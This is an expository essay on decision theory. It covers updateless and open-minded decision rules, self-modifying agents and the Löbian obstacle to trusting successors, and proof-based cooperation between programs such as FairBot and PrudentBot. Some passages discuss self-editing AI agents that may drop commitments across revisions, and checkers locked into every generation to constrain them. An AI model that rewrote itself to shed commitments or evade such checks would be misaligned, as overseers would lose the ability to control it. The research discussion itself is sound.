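An agent who knew exactly which situations she would face could make exceptions. If only a quiz-show host would ever need the digit from her, she could plan to work it out for him and disregard it everywhere else. In practice she does not know this, so she has to decide from her prior which information may influence her. Soto holds that no rule can settle this independently of the agent's beliefs.

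Agents with different priors may therefore adopt incompatible policies. Suppose each driver is 95% sure that the other will yield to somebody who is bound to dare. Binding oneself to dare is then worth 0.05 × (−10) = −0.5, which is better than the −1 each expects from being known to yield. Both drivers bind themselves, since that is the best policy by their own priors, and both get −10. If one of them had put the chance at 80%, daring would have been worth −2 to that driver, who would have yielded and avoided the crash.

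Soto argues that greater intelligence may not help, because cleverer agents find better ways to get a larger share as well as better ways to cooperate. He compares this to trying to beat a copy of oneself at Go, which doesn't get easier as one improves. He thinks most superintelligent systems are unlikely to settle on the same degree of updatelessness.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that Soto had misdescribed the idea. An updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because it responds to each piece of information in the way its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and called his talk of agents being scared to learn a caricature. His argument is about whether an agent should let its *actions* depend on the information, a choice it still has to make from a prior that may be poor. His point seems right, since both drivers in the example could know everything about the crash they were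 heading for and still carry out their policies.

Another reader proposed that agents take account of everything they calculate but remain updateless about what they observe. They would then have no reason to avoid thinking, though they would lose money to a predictor who used digits of pi. Such predictors are presumably rare. Soto doubted that anyone can clearly separate calculation from observation, and pointed out that an agent who adopts this rule is still at a disadvantage if others do not. A third reader attributed the problem to the hope of reducing games between several players to one player's decision, which he thought impossible except in very simple cases. Soto largely agreed, but added that there may be practical remedies for the situations agents actually face.

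### Open-minded updatelessness

A possibility that an agent has never conceived is harder to plan for, because the agent's prior does not cover it. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) call an agent closed-minded if it ignores such discoveries and keeps to its plan. Sometimes the agent cannot keep to its plan, for instance if it is playing a board game and discovers a rule that forbids the move it had planned.

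An open-minded agent instead works out what probabilities it should have assigned at the start if it had thought of the new possibility, and which policy would have been best under that revised prior. It then follows that policy, provided the policy is consistent with what it has already done.

Macé and colleagues illustrate this with the game of Chicken. Alice faces a driver who predicts her perfectly and chooses his best reply, so she adopts a policy of daring and expects him to swerve. When he dares, it occurs to her for the first time that some drivers dare whatever anyone else does. Macé and colleagues call these drivers crazy, a label that also covers anyone who dares by mistake. Let p be the prior probability that Alice thinks she should have given to meeting a crazy driver. An ordinary driver who foresaw that she would dare would have swerved, so a policy of daring is worth −10p.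 A policy of swerving when the other driver dares is worth −1, so she should swerve if p is above 1/10.

An agent who simply updated would swerve whatever p was, because with the other car coming at her, swerving gets her −1 and crashing gets her −10. But if Alice thinks p should have been 0.05, she keeps her commitment and crashes. Learning that she has been unlucky doesn't release her, because being open-minded lets her drop a commitment only if she would not have made it had she thought of crazy drivers at the start.

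The definition relies on the priors an agent "should have assigned", and Macé and colleagues leave open how to find them. Some philosophers have proposed that when an agent discovers a new possibility, the relative probabilities of the old ones should stay the same. Macé and colleagues cite objections from Mahtani and from Steele and Stefánsson, who point out that the discovery may itself affect those relative probabilities. The proposal also offers little guidance on mathematical discoveries. Alice could calculate her new prior and still be unsure whether to treat a digit of pi as something she should have known.

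Soto thinks open-mindedness doesn't remove his trade-off and is only a way to pick partial commitments that seem safe given the agent's current beliefs. A participant in the discussion replied that if the agent knows of specific reasons why staying open-minded would harm it, such as punishment by others, open-mindedness can itself give it reason to stop. If it knows of none, it has no grounds for expecting harm. But this still leaves the decision to the agent's current beliefs, which Soto says is unavoidable.

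### A prior that never lets the agent learn

An agent can also go wrong by giving a foolish weight to a possibility it has considered. Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (updateless decision theory), imagines an agent who initially thought it might end up on Earth or in a world of lizards. The lizards reward anyone whose policy on Earth is to refuse counterfactual muggings. If the reward is large enough, the agent keeps refusing for the sake of that reward even after it learns it is on Earth. The standard claim that updateless agents pay the predictor assumes that their prior doesn't include such a world.

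A commenter objected that ordinary agents have the same problem, since someone who updates may still avoid apples all her life because she believes a god will reward her for it after death. Demski grants the parallel but thinks the problem is worse for updateless agents, because an updating agent at least stops caring about the lizards once it is sure it is on Earth. Another commenter suggested that worlds with the opposite rewards would cancel the lizards out. Demski conceded that he had overstated how often such worlds would dominate, but doubted that everything would cancel.

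He develops the worry with an agent that thinks puppies and rainbows are equally likely to be what is valuable, and that will find out which before it acts. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows are valuable, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if puppies are. Under each hypothesis, value may depend only on what happens in the world where that hypothesis is true, or equally on what happens in the other world. Demski calls the second kind of hypothesis a "nosy neighbour".

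| Policy | Value if each hypothesis counts only its own world | Value if each counts both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Make whatever proves valuable | 95 | 95 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |

In the left column, the updateless agent does best by acting on what it learns. In the right column, it makes rainbows even after learning that only puppies matter, because rainbows are easier to produce and, under the rainbow hypothesis, have value in both worlds. Demski thinks such hypotheses are hard to exclude from a broad prior.

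Demski's own remedy came later, in *Geometric UDT* (2025), which offers an explicit model of some of the ideas behind open-minded updatelessness. He divides the prior into hypotheses and treats them as parties to a bargain. If they reach no agreement, the agent simply updates on what it learns. Otherwise it chooses the policy π that maximises the product of the gains over this fallback,

∏ₕ [Uₕ(π) − Uₕ(fallback)],

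where Uₕ is the expected utility of a policy according to hypothesis h. This is the economist John Nash's solution to bargaining problems.

In the nosy-neighbour case, the fallback gives the rainbow hypothesis 100 and the puppy hypothesis 90. Always making rainbows would give them 200 and 0. This is worse than the fallback under the puppy hypothesis, so the rule excludes it and the agent keeps acting on what it learns. But the rule can also undo a commitment that updateless agents were supposed to keep. If "heads" and "tails" are separate hypotheses in counterfactual mugging, paying is a pure loss under "tails", so no bargain would include it. The agent pays only if a single hypothesis covers both results of a fair toss. Which commitments survive therefore depends on how the agent divides its prior into hypotheses.

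### The price of a release clause

Alice's open-mindedness works like a release clause in a contract. She will dare unless she discovers a possibility that would have changed her policy from the start. If she decides that she should have thought crazy and ordinary drivers equally likely, the clause releases her when the other driver dares. Against a crazy driver, she then avoids a crash and gets −1 instead of −10.

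The same clause leaves her worse off against an ordinary driver. He foresees that if he dares, she will think of crazy drivers and swerve, so he dares and she gets −1. Without the clause, he would have swerved and she would have got 0.

| Alice's commitment | Ordinary driver | Crazy driver | Average if equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare whatever she discovers | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Dare, with the release clause | −1 | −1 | −1 |
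| Dare, unless she sees proof that he is crazy | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |

The clause gains Alice 9 with probability p and loses her 1 with probability 1 − p, so it is worth having if 9p > 1 − p, or p > 1/10. Macé and colleagues conclude that an agent who can discover new possibilities can't always both follow the policy that is best by its revised prior and be safe from people who exploit its discoveries. They describe a version of open-mindedness that keeps the old commitment whenever revising it would invite exploitation. That version leaves Alice with −5 on average. They prefer the version that is sometimes exploited.

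In the last row of the table, we assume that Alice can see something an ordinary driver could not fake. This lets her avoid most of the trade-off, because an ordinary driver cannot release her from her commitment by acting like a crazy one. The clause in the middle row has a large drawback because daring triggers it, and both kinds of driver can dare.

It also matters whether the other party wants the agent to be released from the commitment. The ordinary driver in Chicken does, but the driver who rescues the traveller in the desert does not. Suppose the traveller will pay unless he discovers something that would have changed his policy, for example that the driver had sabotaged his car. With the payoffs used earlier, the driver gets 2 if he is paid, −1 if he is not and 0 if he leaves. If he thinks the traveller will find grounds for release with probability r, giving the lift is worth 2(1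 − r) − r = 2 − 3r to him, so he still stops as long as r is below two-thirds. An exception for sabotage poses little risk to an honest driver. Letting the traveller decide for himself what counts as a discovery is a greater risk, because by the time they reach town he would like to find one, just as the man with a personal rule would like to find an exception to it.

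## Agents that rewrite themselves and must trust the result

Parfit's traveller cannot make himself trustworthy in the desert just by deciding to. A computer program in his place might manage it, if it can edit the code it uses to make choices. Before the driver looks at it, the program replaces its old decision rule with one that pays its rescuers. By rewriting itself, the program does what a hypnotist might have done for Kavka's toxin drinker, whose contract forbade hiring one.

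The edit is a physical act, and if the program deletes every instruction it could use to keep the money, the commitment is physically enforced. But the program may instead change only how its later self weighs the options. The later self could then keep the money without being punished, yet it pays because of its decision rule, so the enforcement is logical. The driver has to work out what the new code will do before relying on such a promise, and the program has to do the same before making the edit.

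### What a causal theorist installs

Causal decision theory recommends this edit because the driver has not made her forecast yet. The edit can change that forecast, so the better chance of rescue counts as an effect of the edit.

The recommendation changes if the prediction is based on older information. Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes the successor that a causal decision theorist would write if it expected to face Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent edits itself at 7 a.m. and faces the two boxes at noon. The predictor is right 99% of the time and uses a copy of the agent's code. She made the copy at either 8 a.m. or 6 a.m. If she made it at 6, she also has to predict the edit. Let p be the probability that the opaque box is full if she made the copy at 6.

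| Predictor copied the code | Value of a one-boxing successor | Value of a two-boxing successor | Agent installs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 8, after the edit | $990,000 | $11,000 | One-boxing |
| At 6, before the edit | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | Two-boxing |

In the second row, nothing the agent does at 7 can change p, so it rewrites itself to take both boxes and gain the extra $1,000. The predictor can foresee this from the 6 a.m. code, so the successor usually finds the opaque box empty. The result is the same if the predictor waits until 11 to work out her forecast, as long as she uses the 6 a.m. copy.

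The agent adds an exception to the simpler rule of always taking one box if it thinks it may meet a predictor whose information dates from before 7 a.m. on the first day. It expects to gain $1,000 by taking both boxes from her. According to Arbital, every later descendant keeps the same cut-off, so the agent will still take both boxes from such a predictor after a thousand revisions.

The cut-off depends on when the agent first had the chance to edit itself. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) considers a predictor who uses the agent's genes to predict her choice. A causal theorist who commits at any time after birth still commits to taking both boxes, because the commitment cannot affect her genes. If she could choose her genes before birth, she would choose ones that made her take one box. So the policy that a causal theorist considers best in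 advance depends on when she evaluates it.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives a related example with copies in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If a programmer can change an agent's code after someone has copied it, she should make the agent defect, because the copy keeps the old code. Causal decision theory gets this case right. But if the agent edits its own code and its copy has the same opportunity, both follow the same reasoning and install defection. In the paper's version of the game, each then gets 1 instead of the 2 they could have had by cooperating.

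The same researchers describe a threat against an artificial agent that trades stocks. A blackmailer has a virus that would cost both of them at least $150 million, and he will release it only if he is sure that the agent will pay $100 million to stop it. If he hasn't yet read the agent's code, an agent that follows causal decision theory does well to rewrite itself to refuse. If he already has a copy, the agent assumes its edit cannot affect whether he releases the virus, so it rewrites itself to pay, which he can also foresee.

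Yudkowsky and Soares report that some causal theorists, including the philosophers Burgess and Joyce, accept this split between old and new predictions and hold that such inconsistency over time is rational. If a theory implies that agents should stop using it as soon as they can, Yudkowsky and Soares give it credit for exposing its own flaws but consider it a poor candidate for the correct theory of rational choice.

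### Löb's theorem

The program that promised to pay may edit itself again on the way to town. Its new rule gives it no reason to restore the old one, but it may replace itself with a faster or cleverer successor whose choices it cannot predict. Researchers call this the tiling problem. *Seeking Collaborators* says a set of properties "tiles" if no self-modification will change them when predecessor and successor both have them.

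The strictest safeguard is to require a proof that a change is worthwhile before the agent makes it. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) discusses an early design of this kind, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites its code only after finding such a proof. Whether such an agent can approve a successor that also relies on proofs depends on what a formal theory can prove about itself.

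Let T be a consistent theory that includes Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. The notation T ⊢ φ means that T proves the sentence φ. Logicians can code sentences and proofs as numbers, so T can also express facts about its own proofs. The sentence □φ states that a proof of φ exists in T. Löb's theorem, in the form given by Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, is

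if T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

The sentence □φ → φ expresses trust in T: if T proves φ, then φ is true. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only for sentences φ that it already proves. When φ is 0 = 1, □φ → φ amounts to the claim that T is consistent, so if T proved its own consistency, it would also prove 0 = 1. This special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The proof uses three facts about provability, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) calls the Löb conditions:

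- If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ.
- T ⊢ □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ).
- T ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

It also uses a self-referential sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to □ψ → φ. Since ψ implies □ψ → φ, the first two conditions give □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ). The third gives □ψ → □□ψ, so T proves □ψ → □φ. Suppose T also proves □φ → φ. Then it proves □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to ψ, so it proves ψ. By the first condition it proves □ψ, and therefore φ.

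Barasz and colleagues use Löb's theorem to derive cooperation between programs, but the theorem is an obstacle for an agent that wants to trust its successor.

### Why the agent cannot trust a successor like itself

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe the obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Suppose a program has promised a lender that its reserves will never fall below $1 million. It acts only after proving, in a formal theory T, that the action keeps this promise. Suppose also that it could hand control to a faster successor that follows the same rule and also uses T.

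For any action b, let S(b) be the sentence "if the successor does b, the promise is kept". From the successor's code, the program can prove

successor does b → □S(b),

because the successor acts only when it has a proof. To approve the successor, the program needs S(b) itself for every b. It could get there with the further step □S(b) → S(b), but by Löb's theorem T proves this only where it already proves S(b). The successor's reliance on proofs therefore gives the program no help. It would have to establish the safety of each action for itself in advance, which is hopeless if the successor is much cleverer.

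This is odd, because the program already acts on proofs in T. If the successor shows it a finished proof of S(b), the program can check the proof and accept S(b). The difficulty is approving all the successor's future proofs at once. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) likewise distinguishes accepting one judgement from affirming every judgement another agent might make. It adds that an agent considering a change to its own code cannot even affirm that its reasoning before the change is sound.

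The problem also arises outside arithmetic, in logics of knowledge and belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* shows that several standard logics of this kind become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences. Most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy use one of these logics. The paper proposes two alternatives that avoid the inconsistency. Any such alternative has to give up a Löb condition, self-referential sentences, or the unrestricted principle that whatever one knows or believes is true.

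But the program can trust a successor that uses a weaker theory. Barasz and colleagues describe a tower of theories that starts with Peano Arithmetic (PA). Each theory PA+(n+1) adds to PA+n the axiom that PA+n is consistent. Suppose the program reasons in PA+3 and its successor in PA+2, and that both can represent the relevant events as calculations. If the successor's actions ever took the reserves below $1 million, PA+2 could prove the breach by calculating what happened. If PA+2 had also proved that there would be no breach, it would be inconsistent, but PA+3 includes the axiom that PA+2 is consistent. The program can therefore trust the successor's proofs about the reserves.

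The successor can approve only an agent that uses PA+1, which can approve only one that uses PA. After three revisions, the last agent uses PA and cannot approve another that does. Starting at PA+1000 would allow a thousand revisions, but each generation would still be able to prove less than its parent.

### Other ways round the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical constructions that avoid this descent, but thought these only partly addressed the underlying puzzle. *Paradoxes of rational agency* instead considers forbidding the second agent to act, which would make it a theorem-proving assistant. The first agent could then check each result before using it, but would no longer delegate any decisions.

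*Working through a small tiling result*, an online post from 2025, revives an older idea. The program proves only that a safety proof will exist whenever the successor acts, which is the step it could already take in the example above. Somebody who trusts T can conclude from this that the successor will keep the promise, but the program itself never proves it. The post predicts that the method will be brittle.

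Others have given up certainty. In a reply beneath *Seeking Collaborators*, one researcher reports losing interest in approaches based on Löb's theorem, because probabilistic results seem strong enough and their solutions look less suspicious. An early result of this kind came from Christiano and colleagues in 2013. They showed that an agent can assign probabilities P to sentences about P itself and satisfy a reflection principle:

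if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

An agent that gives φ a probability of 0.7 is thus certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, or in any narrower range around 0.7, but not that it is exactly 0.7. The margin is necessary because of sentences such as G, which is equivalent to "P(G) is below 0.5". If P(G) were below 0.5, the agent would be certain of this and therefore of G, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were above 0.5, the agent would be certain that G was false, so P(G) would be 0. P(G) must therefore be exactly 0.5, but if the agent were certain of that, it would again be certain that G was false. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probabilistic reflection as a partial way around the obstacle. The 2013 result shows that suitable probabilities exist, but gives no program that computes them.

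Garrabrant and colleagues supplied a computable method in *Logical Induction* (2016). Their algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them as it calculates. It treats the probabilities as market prices, and sets them so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Let Pₙ(φ) be the probability of φ on day n, and let f(n) be a later day. The algorithm's self-trust property is roughly

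Pₙ(φ | P_f(n)(φ) ≥ p) ≳ p,

where ≳ means that any shortfall vanishes as n grows. For example, the algorithm may give a sentence a probability of 0.3 today. But on the supposition that it will give the sentence at least 0.9 next year, its probability today is already about 0.9 or higher. The exact theorem blurs the threshold slightly, because sentences like G also cause trouble here.

The property does not conflict with Löb's theorem, since the algorithm never treats its later self as certain to be right. But the trust is only approximate, and the theorem that establishes the property doesn't specify how soon the approximation becomes good. The property also covers only the same algorithm after more calculation, whereas a self-modifying agent may want a successor with a different design. A promise also depends on what the successor does, and a successor with accurate beliefs may still not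 want to keep it. MATS's *Abram Demski* describes his more recent work on when one logical inductor should trust another, where one represents human scientific and philosophical progress and the other represents progress by AI.

### Agents with no reason to edit themselves

An agent's commitments would be safer if it had no wish to change its decision rule. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport prove a result of this kind in *Understanding Trust* (2025), which *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a later manuscript, restates. Let π be the agent's policy, u its utility, o an observation and m an action that modifies the agent. For an updateless agent,

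E(u | π(o) = m) ≤ maxₐ E(u | π(o) = a),

where a ranges over ordinary actions. In other words, the agent never strictly prefers to edit itself.

In the proof, a self-modification fixes what the agent will do in some later situation, and it is worth as much as taking an ordinary action now and making that same choice later. Suppose a traveller in the desert could rewrite itself to pay its rescuer once in town. An updateless traveller would gain nothing from the edit because it would pay anyway, but a causal traveller would be rescued only with the edit, because it would otherwise keep the money.

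The theorem assumes that the agent is logically omniscient, meaning that it knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. This removes much of the difficulty, which arose because the agent could not predict its successor's actions. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that if an omniscient agent knows its future actions will be rational, it can predict exactly which policy it will follow. When the paper appeared, results for successors whose actions the agent cannot predict covered only limited decision procedures, such as accepting any option above a fixed standard.

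The theorem also assumes that self-modifications always work as intended. In *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026), Demski says his next paper, *Communication & Trust*, drops this assumption and treats every action as having some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation.

*Tiling Without Omniscience* claims to replace omniscience with learning. The agent may temporarily overestimate the value of editing itself, but the average size of this error over time tends to zero. The manuscript derives this either from assumptions about how the agent's choices in different situations affect one another, or from a commitment to keep trying every relevant combination of choices. It still assumes that a self-modification fixes one later choice without changing how the agent learns. It leaves open what happens if the successor learns differently, which is the case that matters for an agent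 building a cleverer one.

### Keeping a promise through many revisions

An average that tends to zero is weak protection for a commitment, because one bad edit may end it permanently. Suppose the first revision has a one in two chance of dropping the promise to the lender, the second a one in three chance, the third one in four, and so on. The chance of losing the promise at any particular revision tends to zero. But the chance that it survives 99 revisions is

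1/2 × 2/3 × … × 99/100 = 1/100.

The promise has a lasting chance of survival only if the risk from each revision shrinks fast enough for the sum of the risks to be finite. If each revision carries the same 1% risk, the promise has about a 37% chance of surviving a hundred of them. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* requires only approximate trust in a successor over a bounded period. That may be enough for a short loan, but it gives little assurance to a lender who expects repayment after many such periods.

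Testing each successor before it takes over may not reveal what its own successors will be like. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues studied coding agents that edit their own code. Earlier work had favoured agents that scored best on programming tests, assuming they would also produce the most promising later versions. Wang and colleagues found a mismatch between an agent's score and its potential for further self-improvement. Their finding concerns ability, but a successor that keeps a promise in every test could likewise produce one that breaks it.

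A checker that examined each proposed successor would also have to reject some good ones. *The Self-Improvement Problem* studies such checks using programs whose behaviour depends on their own descriptions. One simple program runs the checker on itself, then breaks its promise if the checker approves it and keeps its promise otherwise. A checker that never approves a promise-breaker cannot approve this program, which then keeps its promise. An agent that insists on certainty must therefore give up some harmless improvements.

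The agent could instead exempt part of its code from revision. Suppose every generation has to contain the same checker, which reasons in PA and blocks any action it cannot prove compatible with the promise. A lender who reasons in PA+1 can prove that every generation will keep the promise, however many there are. No generation has to prove its successor trustworthy, because none can remove the checker. But the promise then holds because of locked code, which is physical enforcement.

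## Conditional commitments between programs that read each other's code

If each player in a Prisoner's Dilemma commits to cooperating only if the other does, it isn't obvious that the two commitments settle what either player will do. If the players are programs that can read each other's code, each may be able to work out, before acting, what the other will do.

### From conditional strategies to program games

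In a 1971 book, Nigel Howard studied conditional commitments, which are strategies that fix a player's action for each action the other might take. According to Bastianello and Ismail, he let only one player at a time use such a strategy, while the other had to choose a fixed action.

Two players' conditional strategies may not determine a single outcome. In an example from Bastianello and Ismail, Ann and Bob are each thinking of going on holiday. Suppose Ann will go if and only if Bob goes, while Bob will go if and only if Ann stays at home. No pair of choices fits both rules. If each will go if and only if the other does, two outcomes fit, since they can both go or both stay at home.

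A program game avoids this difficulty because each player's action depends on the text of the other's program. The players submit their programs first. Each program then receives the other's text as input and outputs an action. Write run(π₁, π₂) for the action that program π₁ outputs when it reads π₂. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, define player 1's payoff from a pair of programs as

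U₁(π₁, π₂) = u₁(run(π₁, π₂), run(π₂, π₁)),

where u₁ is the payoff in the original game, and player 2's payoff in the same way. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could get a higher U by submitting a different one. The definition assumes that every program eventually stops and outputs an action, whichever program it faces.

Submitting a program is a physical commitment, because the player cannot change the program's action afterwards. But no court or penalty makes anyone submit a cooperative program. A player has reason to do so only if the other program will respond to it, and that response depends on a logical relation between the two programs' code.

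The equilibria of the original game remain. If both players submit programs that always defect, neither can gain by submitting something else, since the other program will defect whatever code it reads. But new equilibria also appear when programs can read each other's code.

### Cooperation between identical texts

R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each described a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Barasz and colleagues call this program CliqueBot. Moshe Tennenholtz arrived at the same program in 2004 and introduced the idea of program equilibrium.

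With the payoffs used earlier, two copies of CliqueBot cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player submits any other program, CliqueBot defects because the texts differ, and that player gets 0 at most. Switching programs therefore loses at least 2, whereas defecting in the ordinary game would gain 1, so two copies of CliqueBot are an equilibrium. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

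But this cooperation breaks easily. If one player adds a blank line, renames a variable or translates the program into another language, the program still follows the same rule, but the texts no longer match, so both programs defect and both players get 0. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". A programmer could add a list of other acceptable texts, but would have to work out in advance which programs belonged on it.

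### Punishment and the folk theorems

Comparing texts can support many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, state the general result, which Tennenholtz proved. It is a folk theorem, a name that game theorists give to results showing that a wide range of payoffs can occur in equilibrium. A set of payoffs is possible in a program equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions:

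- It is feasible, which means that the players could produce it by choosing their actions independently, at random if necessary.
- It is individually rational, which means that each player i gets at least the minimax payoff, min over s₋ᵢ of max over aᵢ of uᵢ(aᵢ, s₋ᵢ).

Player i's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the other players can hold her to when she plays her best reply to their strategies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 0, because the worst the other player can do is defect, and her best reply is to defect too.

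To support a particular outcome, each player submits a program that checks the text of the others' programs. If all the texts are as expected, each program plays its part in the outcome. If one player has submitted a different program, the others' programs play the strategy that holds her to her minimax payoff, so she has no reason to deviate from any outcome that gives her at least that much. The programs carry out the punishment even if it hurts the players who submitted them, so the threat is credible in a way that many of Schelling's threats are not.

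Many outcomes become possible because the punishment depends on whether a player deviated, not on whether the expected outcome was fair. Suppose the row player's program always cooperates with the expected text, and the column player's program cooperates with it only 40% of the time. The row player gets 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × (−1) = 0.2 on average, and the column player gets 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.6. This is an equilibrium because if either player submits a different program, the other's program defects and the deviator gets no more than 0.

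Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Lehrer and Samet proved a similar folk theorem in 2010 for conditional commitment devices in general. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, report that Kalai et al. had human institutions in mind, such as firms that compete on price or sign contracts. Tennenholtz's programs can randomise while they run. Kalai et al.'s devices are deterministic, but the players can choose among them at random and decide whether to make them readable.

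Harsher punishments make even more outcomes possible. Bastianello and Ismail assume that all players get the worst payoff in the game if their conditional strategies fail to single out an outcome. With four or more players, every combination of actions can then occur in equilibrium, including ones that are bad for everyone, because the players can choose strategies under which anyone who deviates alone causes such a failure.

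A folk theorem shows which outcomes could be stable, but not how players would come to expect the same one. For example, if the row player submits a text-matching program that requires a payoff of 2.6 and the column player submits one that requires an equal split, the texts differ and both programs defect.

### FairBot and cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that responds to how its opponent behaves rather than how its opponent's code is written. Their FairBot cooperates with a program X if and only if Peano Arithmetic (PA) proves that X cooperates with FairBot. If PA proves only true statements about such programs, FairBot is unexploitable, because it cooperates only after finding a proof that the other program will cooperate with it.

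When FairBot meets another FairBot, both cooperate. Each searches for a proof that the other cooperates and finds one, even though the other's choice depends on the result of its own search. Vladimir Slepnev first showed this in an unpublished draft. The proof uses Löb's theorem, which was an obstacle to an agent trusting its successor's proofs but here helps establish cooperation.

Let A be the sentence "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B the sentence "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". As before, □A means that a proof of A exists.

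1. PA ⊢ □A → B and PA ⊢ □B → A. Both follow from the code. If there is a proof that FairBot₁ cooperates, FairBot₂ will find it and cooperate, and the same holds the other way round.
2. PA ⊢ (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B). This combines the two parts of line 1.
3. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). Anyone who has a proof that both programs cooperate can extract a proof about each.
4. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). This follows from lines 2 and 3.
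5. PA ⊢ A ∧ B. Line 4 has the form "if this sentence is provable, it is true", so by Löb's theorem PA proves the sentence.

Line 4 establishes only that if there is a proof that both programs cooperate, then they do cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists. Each program finds it and cooperates, and neither has to go first.

The same argument does not prove that both programs defect. FairBot searches only for proofs of cooperation, so a proof of defection does not itself make it defect. To derive FairBot's defection from such a proof, PA would also have to prove that no proof of cooperation exists. This would require PA to prove its own consistency, which it cannot do.

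FairBot also cooperates with versions of itself in other programming languages, because the argument depends only on what the programs do. The two versions can use different theories. Barasz and colleagues point out that a FairBot that uses PA+1, which adds the axiom that PA is consistent, cooperates with one that uses PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. Two versions cooperate whenever their theories share a part that can prove the five lines.

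### PrudentBot and unconditional cooperators

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates, and gets 2. It could have defected without consequence and got 3. PrudentBot corrects this by adding a test. It cooperates with X if and only if

PA ⊢ "X cooperates with PrudentBot" and PA+1 ⊢ "X defects against DefectBot",

where DefectBot is the program that always defects. CooperateBot fails the second test because it cooperates even with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it.

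The second test needs the stronger theory. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so if it also proved that DefectBot cooperates, it would be inconsistent. But PA cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that FairBot's search will fail. PA+1 can prove this because its extra axiom is that PA is consistent.

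FairBot therefore passes the second test, so whether PrudentBot cooperates with it depends only on the first. The two programs are in the same position as two FairBots, so both cooperate by the same argument. PrudentBot also defects against DefectBot, so it passes its own second test and cooperates with copies of itself.

The table shows the payoff to the player who submits the program on the left.

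| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | Exact copy | Rewritten copy | FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Barasz and colleagues prove that a program of this kind needs a test involving some third program. Suppose a program decides using only what it can prove about how its opponent treats it. If it can prove that it cooperates with FairBot, it can also prove that FairBot cooperates in return. It can prove the same of CooperateBot, so it must cooperate with CooperateBot too.

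FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues use a deliberately silly example to argue against seeing this as a virtue. Someone with a cold can protect his friends by staying at home. The virus could be described as cooperating with him, since it could mutate and put him in hospital but is very unlikely to do so, yet nobody would infect his friends to return the favour. The example is persuasive about viruses, whose behaviour does not depend on any prediction of what he will do. It is less persuasive if CooperateBot represents a person whose welfare matters, but Barasz and colleagues point out that caring about the other party would change the payoffs, and the game might no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

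No program, including PrudentBot, is the best one to submit against every opponent. For any program X, somebody could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. Barasz and colleagues also describe TrollBot, which cooperates with a program if and only if PA proves that the program cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 2 against TrollBot, while FairBot and PrudentBot get 0. Barasz and colleagues suspect that nobody would write TrollBot except to make trouble, but they have not found a satisfactory definition of optimality that excludes it.

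They also caution against concluding that intelligent agents will cooperate in one-off Prisoner's Dilemmas, since their setting assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code. The Prisoner's Dilemma has an obvious cooperative outcome, but in games with several good outcomes, players using the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot still have to coordinate or bargain.

### Proof search with a length limit

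FairBot has to search through infinitely many possible proofs, which no real program can do. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, introduced a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited resources, and published it in a journal in 2019. Critch and two colleagues then used it to study two programs that search only for proofs of at most k characters:

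- DupocBot(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.
- CupodBot(k), short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", defects if it finds a proof that the other program will defect against it, and otherwise cooperates.

The limit on proof length can change the outcome. CupodBot(10) cooperates with DefectBot because no proof that DefectBot defects fits in ten characters. With a limit of a billion characters, CupodBot finds a proof and defects.

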